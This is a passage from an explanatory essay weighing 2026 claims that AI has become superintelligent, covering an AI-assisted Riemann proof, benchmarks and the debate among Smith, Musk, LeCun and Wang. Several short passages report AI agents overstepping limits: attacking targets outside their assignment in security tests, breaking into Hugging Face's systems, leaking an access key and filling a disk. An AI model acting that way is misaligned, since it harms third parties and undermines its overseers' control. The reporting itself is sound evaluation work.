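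A draft proof released the same day complicates the comparison. Alessandro Masullo wrote its 940 pages without AI, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading them for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft a year earlier than planned, and about eight hours later he added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo had said it was incomplete. If he can repair the gaps, an unaided person will have proved the hypothesis within a year or two of Claude, and Claude's lead will be much smaller than 167 years suggests.

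Claude also had a lot of help. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, told an interviewer after graduating in 2014 that he dreamed of solving this problem. He chose the approach and worked with Claude for months. The proof draws on about fifty years of human work in number theory. He used an internal version of the model, and nobody has published how much computing it needed. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that he gave no procedure that others could repeat, so the result doesn't show what the public version could do by itself.

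Neither Alpöge nor Claude seems to have managed the proof alone. Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis for at least twelve years, and Claude failed in August. This suggests that the partnership was necessary but doesn't prove it, because the model may have improved by October. The achievement fits the definition of "superhuman" if it is credited to the pair. Whether Claude alone meets the definition depends on how much Alpöge's direction contributed, which only he can describe.

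The speed of the proof surprised well-informed people. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested in October that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050. People also now cite the proof as evidence in the wider argument about superintelligence, which Musk, the AI executive Alexandr Wang and Yudkowsky have all joined.

### The Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid such as water:

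∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (resistance to flow), and *f* is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blowup. The speed of real water never becomes infinite, so a blowup would show where the equations stop describing real water.

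In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a blowup in the forced version of the problem, in which the mathematician may choose a smooth outside force *f*. The Clay Institute's official statement of the problem accepts such an answer, but a blowup without a force would be a stronger result, because a force can help drive the fluid towards blowup. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published blowups for three related sets of equations. They used language models, but credited the basic strategy to two mathematicians who had been developing it for years.

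On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced the stronger result, a blowup with no outside force. The newsletter Understanding AI described this as a solution, but it was less certain than the Riemann proof. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people understood them. A readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, came first. The Navier–Stokes argument, which was readable but incomplete, came second. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last, though it was the one that independent checkers had accepted by the following day.

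In October Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues argued that the Lean proof of OpenAI's forced result doesn't correspond to the written one. This can happen when an AI system repairs or replaces steps while translating a written argument into Lean. Lean's kernel then certifies only the translated version, so readers may be relying on a written argument that nobody has checked. The theorem still holds if the Lean code states it correctly, so the criticism affects what mathematicians can learn from the paper more than whether a blowup exists.

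OpenAI's next release, in October, contained several hundred results and involved much less help from people. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, gives the number as 377, most of them from a single prompt, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant ones. These results are better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do with little human direction, but the problems are much less famous, and some may have been open mainly because few people had tried them. Buzzard noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean tests on many of the results.

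### FrontierMath and the Erdős problems

A benchmark can show how reliably a model succeeds, which a single famous proof can't. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Epoch AI later found errors across FrontierMath and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on this version in September 2026. After Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

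The human comparison is weak because, as with any exam, the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. Astra almost certainly beats any individual across the whole set, since each author would struggle with many of the others' problems, but a team of all the authors would get full marks. The score therefore shows a breadth of expertise that no single mathematician has.

Epoch AI's set of Erdős problems tests models on 68 mathematical questions that nobody had solved. They come from the hundreds of open questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Some of his questions are easy to state and very hard to answer. Astra solved 2 of the 68, or about 3 per cent, in a run with a fixed budget.

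The gap between 98 per cent and 3 per cent is partly due to how the problems were selected. FrontierMath contains only problems that somebody could solve, while open problems are those left after people have solved the easier ones. So 3 per cent doesn't mean that Astra is worse than mathematicians at this kind of work. A fair comparison would give human specialists the same 68 problems and an equal budget, and they might well solve none. But two successes are too few to meet a definition that requires a machine to be reliably better than the best people. The fixed budget also matters, since Alpöge and Claude spent months on one problem.

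### Persuasion, forecasting and network attacks

The best evidence outside mathematics concerns persuasion. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers, because people can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

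Neither the debaters nor the canvassers necessarily include the best persuaders alive. Debaters practise winning over judges under formal rules, which is different from changing a stranger's mind. The canvassers were professionals, so beating them shows a large lead over competent workers but not over the best fundraiser. Canvassers on a doorstep can also use their voice, face and sense of when to leave, so the results may depend on how each side is allowed to communicate. Still, the best humans would have to be far better than ordinary professionals to match a threefold lead.

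Forecasting tournaments allow a cleaner comparison, because everybody answers the same questions before the events and a formula scores the answers afterwards. In the Metaculus Cup in the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth out of several hundred entrants, beating most of the people but not the best of them. Models have improved a great deal since, so this result is a poor guide to their current ability. People did not predict the mathematics well. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such tournaments, gave a 10 per cent chance that any additional Clay prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One surprise doesn't show that they are badly calibrated, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

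In computer security, the published figures often compare models only with one another. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In a simulated network, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. These figures don't show how a human team would have done. They also mix ability with behaviour. A first-class human tester who kept to the assignment would score zero, so a low rate might mean that a model couldn't carry out such an attack or that it followed its instructions.

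### Domains and automatic checking

These results cover very few domains. Of the ten in the imaginary test used earlier to compare definitions, mathematics is the only one where they show models reaching the level of the best humans, and most of that evidence is about proving theorems and solving set problems. Nobody has compared the models with the best mathematicians at choosing which questions to ask or at explaining an idea to students. The persuasion results only partly cover negotiation, because a negotiator also has to decide what to concede. The security results don't establish a lead over people, and the forecasting result falls just short of the best humans.

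Most of the successes are in fields where a computer can check the answer. This may be partly because developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a checker accepts the answer. They can't do this with wedding plans, because people would have to grade them and couldn't grade millions. A checker also helps after training. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem, 5,000 attempts should produce about five correct proofs. The proof checker Lean can find these overnight, so nobody has to check all 5,000 by hand.

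Persuasion is the main exception. There is no correct answer to whether a stranger should donate, and no proof checker can verify that an argument is persuasive. Experimenters can still easily measure the outcome by counting the money donated, though this is slower and noisier than checking a proof.

Ease of checking also affects which abilities researchers can demonstrate. Experts disagree about what counts as good work by a historian or head teacher, and results can take years to appear, so it would be hard to show that a model was already better than the best of them. The clustering may therefore reflect the available tests as well as the models' abilities. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann Hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Current systems' failures at some ordinary computer tasks and at open-ended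 research lend this some support.

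## Where current systems fall short of people

General-purpose models still fail at much of the work that people do every week. In June 2026, the best model in one test of office work completed about a fifth of the tasks, which typically take a skilled person a little over an hour and a half each.

Evidence of this kind goes out of date within months, and some weaknesses that once looked fundamental have disappeared. Until 2024 AI systems scored below 20 per cent on Chollet's original grid puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98 per cent. Most of the models that researchers have tested on real work are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which all appear in a ranking by users' votes for the last week of November in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

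### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to Chollet's puzzles, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, presses keys or clicks, and must work out from the results how the game works and how to win. In one game, gravity can pull upwards and clicking a green support removes it. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones. Because the games need no language or specialist knowledge, a model can't win by reproducing something from its training data.

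The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public. For each level, its baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for an agent's score on a game:

score = Σ *l* · min(1.15, (*h*ₗ / *a*ₗ)²) / Σ *l*

Here *h*ₗ is the baseline for level *l* and *a*ₗ is the number of actions the agent took. The upper sum covers the levels the agent completed and the lower sum covers all levels. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A further rule stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. In a game with three levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the second and never finishes the third scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6, or 25 per cent.

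The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1 per cent. However, OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent. Someone could complete every level and still get that score by taking 44 per cent more actions than the baseline on each.

In September GPT-6 Astra took the test with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which controls what tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the 55 games that the foundation keeps for its own evaluations:

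| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It retains the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

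OpenAI had already explained why this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded a model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

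A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and nobody would conclude that she couldn't learn. The human testers had ordinary memories, though no scratch pads or programming tools, so keeping the model's reasoning arguably makes the comparison fairer. The Provider Adapter doesn't give Astra any information about the games, so Astra has to discover the rules itself. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to manage with the minimal interface, and it now publishes both scores.

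Comparisons between models are fair only when the harness is the same. News reports often set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8, although Sol got that score with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the fair comparison as 62.7 per cent for Astra against 7.8 for Sol, and says TNW's earlier coverage made the same mistake. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to finishing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

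With its memory intact, Astra was more efficient than people. At maximum effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. People are still cheaper, however. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. Astra's best run cost $18,817. If it played each of the 55 games once, that is about $340 a game, roughly 20 times what a tester was paid.

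People and AI agents seem to learn the games in fairly similar ways. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and compared 144 of their successful games with published records of AI agents. Both groups used analogies. One person mistook an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one agent recognised a version of peg solitaire. Both groups also corrected about three-quarters of their mistaken beliefs about the rules.

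The clearest difference was that people described rules less precisely than the agents did. Half the human records included a rough description of a rule, such as an enemy that "follows" the player, compared with only 14 per cent of the successful agents' records. One agent noted the exact rows that a guard patrolled and how many moves its round trip took. People also explored more often without a particular hypothesis. Neither habit made them worse players, at least in the games they won. Because the study covered only successful games, it can't show which group gives up or gets stuck more often.

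ARC Prize isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and much real work has neither.

### Finishing office work

XLANG Lab, a research group, tried to capture some of that disorder in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 computer tasks for AI agents. To claim travel expenses in one task, the agent has to read the company's rules, find the right amounts among receipts and bank records, and recover missing employee details from an old report. Halfway through, an email arrives that changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about.

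The researchers measured full completion, which means the agent finished the whole task correctly, and partial credit, which is the share of a task's checkpoints it passed. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Claude Opus 4.8 came first, fully completing 20.6 per cent of tasks and earning an average partial score of 54.8 per cent. If its completed tasks all earned full marks, it averaged about 43 per cent on the rest. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but employers usually care about full completion, because somebody has to find and fix the errors in a half-correct expense claim.

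The agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Each model devoted less than 7 per cent of its effort to finding and fixing its own mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or about $350 per task completed.

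Two years earlier, researchers would have been testing much simpler skills. Tasks in the first version of OSWorld take a person about two minutes, and Opus 4.8 now completes 83.5 per cent of a checked version of that set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 per cent on the new tasks in OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes a task. That score includes partial credit, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8 per cent, not 20.6. This is a large improvement in three months, but the score doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished.

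Agents' Last Exam provides newer figures on how often agents fully complete tasks. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), experts in 55 professional fields contributed more than 1,000 tasks, which agents do in real software. Graders compare the results with reference answers that the agents can't see. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* lists results for 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 per cent of them and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 per cent, a difference of four tasks. With partial credit, their average scores were 77.4 and 73.1 per cent.

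Even the newest models fail more than half of these tasks, though they get most of the way through many of them. The list has no human scores, so we can't tell how a single professional would compare. As with FrontierMath, an expert who contributed some of the tasks might fail many of the others.

### Paid commissions

The Remote Labor Index includes that human comparison. It uses work that clients had commissioned from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI, which developed the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which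 they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That rate matches 38 successes in 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent.

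Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the set-up. Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different centre stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier AI models' designs, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 per cent. The AI judge also couldn't reliably use the professional software.

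An ordinary adult would probably do worse than Fable 5 on the index, because few people can design a ring, animate an advertisement and draw a floor plan. The index compares the model with a specialist in each field, and the specialist's work was better on five projects out of six. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the commissions are also well defined and fairly self-contained. Freelancers have to find clients and work out what they want, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replace a freelancer.

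### Research

Research is less well defined than a commission, because somebody has to decide what is worth finding out and whether the answer is good. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

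Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question their own way may judge other answers harshly. But the pattern is the same as in mathematics, where Alpöge chose the approach and Claude did much of the remaining work.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to how the system would do alone, because the agents might have recovered by themselves in only some of those cases.

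Anthropic estimates that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The growth is probably real even if the level is wrong, because a model that rated its own work too generously would presumably have done so in February too. But newer models may be more generous raters, and nobody outside the company has checked the ratings.

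### Time horizons

A person who delegates work needs to know how often it will go wrong. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises this as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. METR puts the horizon at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

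These numbers describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. A model with a 12-hour horizon can't do 12-hour tasks reliably, since by definition it fails at half of them.

The horizon for 80 per cent success is much shorter than the horizon for 50 per cent. METR fits a curve to the results, and a simplified version shows the difference. Suppose a model's odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are *h*/*t*, where *h* is its 50 per cent horizon. If *h* is 12, the model has even odds on a 12-hour task. An 80 per cent success rate requires odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches only on tasks of three hours or less. For 99 per cent, the limit is about seven minutes. The real curve differs from model to model, but the horizon for an employer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred will always be far shorter than the 50 per cent figure.

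METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models well. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people "at least" 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. Longer tasks are expensive to make because METR has to know how long skilled people would take to do them.

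A long horizon in software doesn't carry over to other work either. Opus 4.8, a successor to the model with the 12-hour horizon, finished only a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates didn't fall as the projects took people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models could finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. A horizon measured in hours makes little sense for work like that.

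Models also often give wrong answers when they should decline to answer. In tests by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, reported by TNW, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, meaning that it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 51 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate for the model it replaced was 92 per cent, but a colleague who gave a wrong answer half the time when she didn't know the right one would still be hard to rely on.

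### Robots and cars

Evidence about physical work is thinner. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Working lines are a better test than a laboratory, but at that rate somebody would have to deal with 40 failures in a shift of 1,000 parts. PYMNTS gives no figure for human workers. Sorting parts is also a much narrower job than cleaning a stranger's kitchen.

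Driverless cars compare better with people. By January 2025 the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had covered 56.7 million miles. Researchers at Waymo found that the taxis had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The taxis run only in certain cities, with detailed maps and staff who can advise them remotely. They are narrow systems, so their record doesn't show that a general-purpose model could drive. LeCun instead emphasises how little practice a teenager needs to learn to drive.

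### Always the first day

People also get better at a job by doing it. According to The Week, Bostrom told Business Insider in August 2026 that current AI lacks this kind of continual learning. He compared using it to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

A model can learn within a single conversation or game, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. But its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts the next one without that knowledge unless someone has saved it. A new employee who had filed 50 expense claims would remember which manager queries taxi receipts and stop repeating last month's mistakes.

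Saved notes can make up for some of this. An agent could keep a file about the manager and read it before each claim. Notes are good for facts, but people also acquire skills they can't write down, such as a feel for which figures look wrong. Finding the right note also gets harder as the file grows. It isn't yet clear whether better notes will be enough or models will have to change their parameters as they work.

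By Chollet's standard of learning efficiency, a system that learns a game in an hour and then forgets it lacks something important. A definition based on performance would count the forgetting as a shortcoming only where it made the results worse.

### Bodies, access and permission

Some failures have nothing to do with intelligence. Stephen Hawking couldn't carry a box upstairs, but that didn't make him a worse physicist. A language model without a robot can't carry one either, but that doesn't rule out superintelligence under most definitions, which cover only cognitive tasks.

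Companies also withhold some of their models' abilities from the public. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, but PYMNTS reports that only approved security customers can use it. If an ordinary customer can't get that help from OpenAI, it doesn't mean that no model could give it.

On one optimistic view, the models are already intelligent enough, and only practical gaps like these remain: memory, tools, bodies and permission. We can test this by supplying whatever is missing and seeing whether the failure goes away, as it did on ARC-AGI-3 once Astra could keep its own reasoning. Some failures at office work may have the same cause, because losing track of a requirement over several hundred steps looks very much like a memory problem.

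Other failures are harder to explain this way. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 had the same screen, inbox and files as a person would. They could ask a simulated user for missing information, but often guessed instead. On the Remote Labor Index, agents had professional software and a whole day, and Fable 5 still made crude prongs. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents needed no help with the engineering but got the research wrong.

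Lack of permission isn't always a purely practical gap either, since people withhold it partly because of how the agents behave. In the safety checks for *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent uploaded a secret access key along with the code it was publishing. Another noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space were left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards of the commercial version, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. If an employer refused to give Sol the company's passwords for this reason, Sol's access would be limited because of a weakness in its judgement.

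## The arguments that superintelligence has already arrived

In 2026 people drew opposite conclusions from much the same mixture of successes and failures. Those who said that superintelligence had already arrived mostly pointed to AI's combination of human and computer abilities, to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or to an older, lower standard that machines had since passed.

### Noah Smith's combination argument

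Noah Smith made the most detailed case in March 2026, in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. (Noahpinion is his newsletter.) His argument has four premises:

1. AI handles language, concepts and patterns about as well as a person does.
2. It keeps the speed and memory that made computers superhuman long before 2022.
3. Together, these let it do mental work that no human can do.
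4. A superintelligence doesn't have to be better than humans at everything. Humans are worse than some animals at some mental tasks, yet we dominate them.

Smith concludes that AI is already superintelligent. He thinks computers had most of what superintelligence requires decades ago. In the 1970s, mathematicians used one to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to a very large number of cases, and the computer checked them all. Smith thinks language models added only the "last mile", the ability to work with words and ideas. His best example of the result is AI's ability to read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions.

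AI systems read much faster than people. If a field has 10,000 papers of 6,000 words each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to read them all.

It is less clear that AI handles concepts as well as a person does. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 lost track of requirements and guessed when they should have asked, and working faster doesn't fix that. An AI that misread 2 per cent of those 10,000 papers would have 200 wrong findings. If a conclusion depended on 50 findings, each with a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only 36 per cent. The AI could use its spare time to reread the papers, which would help if its errors were random but not if it made the same ones every time.

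Smith claims only rough equality here, and he suspects that AI may never get much better than thoughtful people at judgement and taste, because people may already be close to the limit of what is possible. He writes that Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person if asked where to get lunch. If Smith is right about that limit, no machine could meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, which also covers general wisdom and social skills.

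The claim about memory also needs qualifying, because a language model's parameters keep only an approximate trace of its training text. The model can inaccurately reproduce a paper that a database would return word for word. With a search tool it can retrieve the exact text, but so can a person with a search engine. The model's advantage over that person is that it reads faster, though it normally doesn't retain what it has read after the task ends.

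Smith's third premise would count a company with a good library as superintelligent. Its 2,000 employees could read five of the papers each and finish in two hours, which no individual could do either. They would need much longer to combine what they had learned, and Bostrom doesn't count a company as a single intellect, but neither point is part of the premise. The premise would also count the computer that checked the four-colour theorem. To exclude it, Smith has to appeal to breadth, so his argument again depends on how well AI handles concepts in many different fields.

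Smith defends AI's unevenness by pointing out that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and that his rabbit is better at telling sounds apart. The chimpanzee example is disputed, since Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that people who practised the memory test could do about as well as the chimpanzee. But Smith is right that a few weaknesses don't disqualify a mind from being superintelligent, and Bostrom's definition allows for some.

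However, the comparison with animals changes the definition from ability at mental tasks to dominance, and current AI falls short of that standard on Smith's own account. He bets that it could defeat humans and take control of the Earth if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He admits he might be wrong about this today, but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years. AI doesn't have those things yet, so his bet doesn't show that it is already dominant.

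Smith's evidence from mathematics supports a more modest claim. He quotes an article reporting that AI tools had helped move about 100 of Paul Erdős's problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. Most of that help was improved literature search, though in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. Finding a forgotten result among millions of papers is the kind of work where reading speed matters most.

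### Musk and the Riemann hypothesis

Musk's argument was much shorter. On 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge announced the proof, Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived beyond doubt, and welcomed readers to the singularity. El Cronista (2026) reports that he was replying to the commentator Liv Boeree, who had joked that the zeros of a 19th-century function now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company. He named no model and gave no further evidence, but a day earlier he had already credited the proof to superintelligence. His reasoning was presumably something like this:

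1. The best mathematicians failed for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis.
2. AI has now proved it.
3. A machine that can solve what the best human minds could not is superintelligent.

Nobody disputes the long record of failure, but the credit is harder to assign because Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude for months. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have produced it alone. He added that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. That goes too far, since human mathematicians guide one another all the time, and a doctoral student who needs a supervisor doesn't lack general intelligence. Alpöge's role is a better objection to the claim of superintelligence, because a mind far better than the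 best mathematicians shouldn't need one of them to guide it.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz described the partnership as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A racehorse is far faster than its rider and can fairly be called superhuman at running, but it still depends on the rider to choose the course.

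Even if Claude deserved all the credit, one landmark would not establish superintelligence. Mathematicians had tried to prove the four-colour theorem since the 1850s, and they succeeded in 1976 only because a computer did work they could not do by hand. By Musk's reasoning, superintelligence would have arrived then. He could answer that Claude contributed ideas, while the 1976 computer only checked cases that people had given it. That difference is important, but it makes Claude resemble a great mathematician, who may not be much good at anything else.

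Some mathematicians doubt that the proof has taught them much. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He compared the work to strip mining. This complaint is about the proof's value to people. It doesn't help to decide how intelligent Claude is, because either a mind far beyond ours or a long search by a much simpler program might well produce proofs that we can't learn from.

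Musk has a financial interest in the subject. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Musk was promoting SpaceX's own plans for superintelligence the same day. His interest is a good reason to check what he says, but it doesn't make the claim false, and here he was praising a competitor's model.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun replied to Musk within hours, calling current AI "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that AI still hadn't reached level-5 driving, in which a car drives itself everywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

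NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports some replies to LeCun. One user pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, not 20 hours. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours, so LeCun's figure greatly understates the experience a new driver has before the first lesson. But LeCun had also mentioned the billions of hours of driving data available to Musk. Even one billion hours is 10,000 times the teenager's total waking hours, so people still seem to learn far more from each hour.

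Another user objected that driverless taxis already carry paying customers and drive better than people. Waymo's crash record supports this in the cities it serves. Level 5 is also a strange requirement for a machine that is supposed to match people, since many human drivers couldn't cope with every road in all weather.

LeCun was testing for breadth, which Musk's argument ignores, so his reply works against Musk even though neither driving nor tidying a room is a standard test of intellect. It works less well against a definition that covers only cognitive tasks. An eight-year-old clearing a table uses perception and planning, which are cognitive, but she also uses her hands, which no engineer has matched, so a robot might fail only because it lacks her dexterity. A definition that covers "virtually all" tasks also allows some exceptions, so LeCun would have to show that these failures are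 examples of a much larger group.

He also has an interest, so the same rule applies to him as to Musk. He left Meta to start a company that is pursuing an alternative to large language models.

### Whether the ability extends to other work

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks failures like these no longer come from a lack of intelligence. He argued this on the day of Musk's post, citing a surprise from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at the AIME, a mathematics competition for American teenagers. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, Wang believes the hardest AIME problems require more raw intelligence than everyday work in engineering or business. The models of 2024 couldn't do that work, which he attributes to a lack of knowledge, context and practical skills. Researchers spent the next two years supplying these, and the models became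 good at programming and computer security.

Wang expects the same thing to happen on a larger scale. He considers the Riemann hypothesis harder than the hardest problems in almost every other field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes Wang's conclusion that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Plumbing means connecting models to the software, data and equipment they need.

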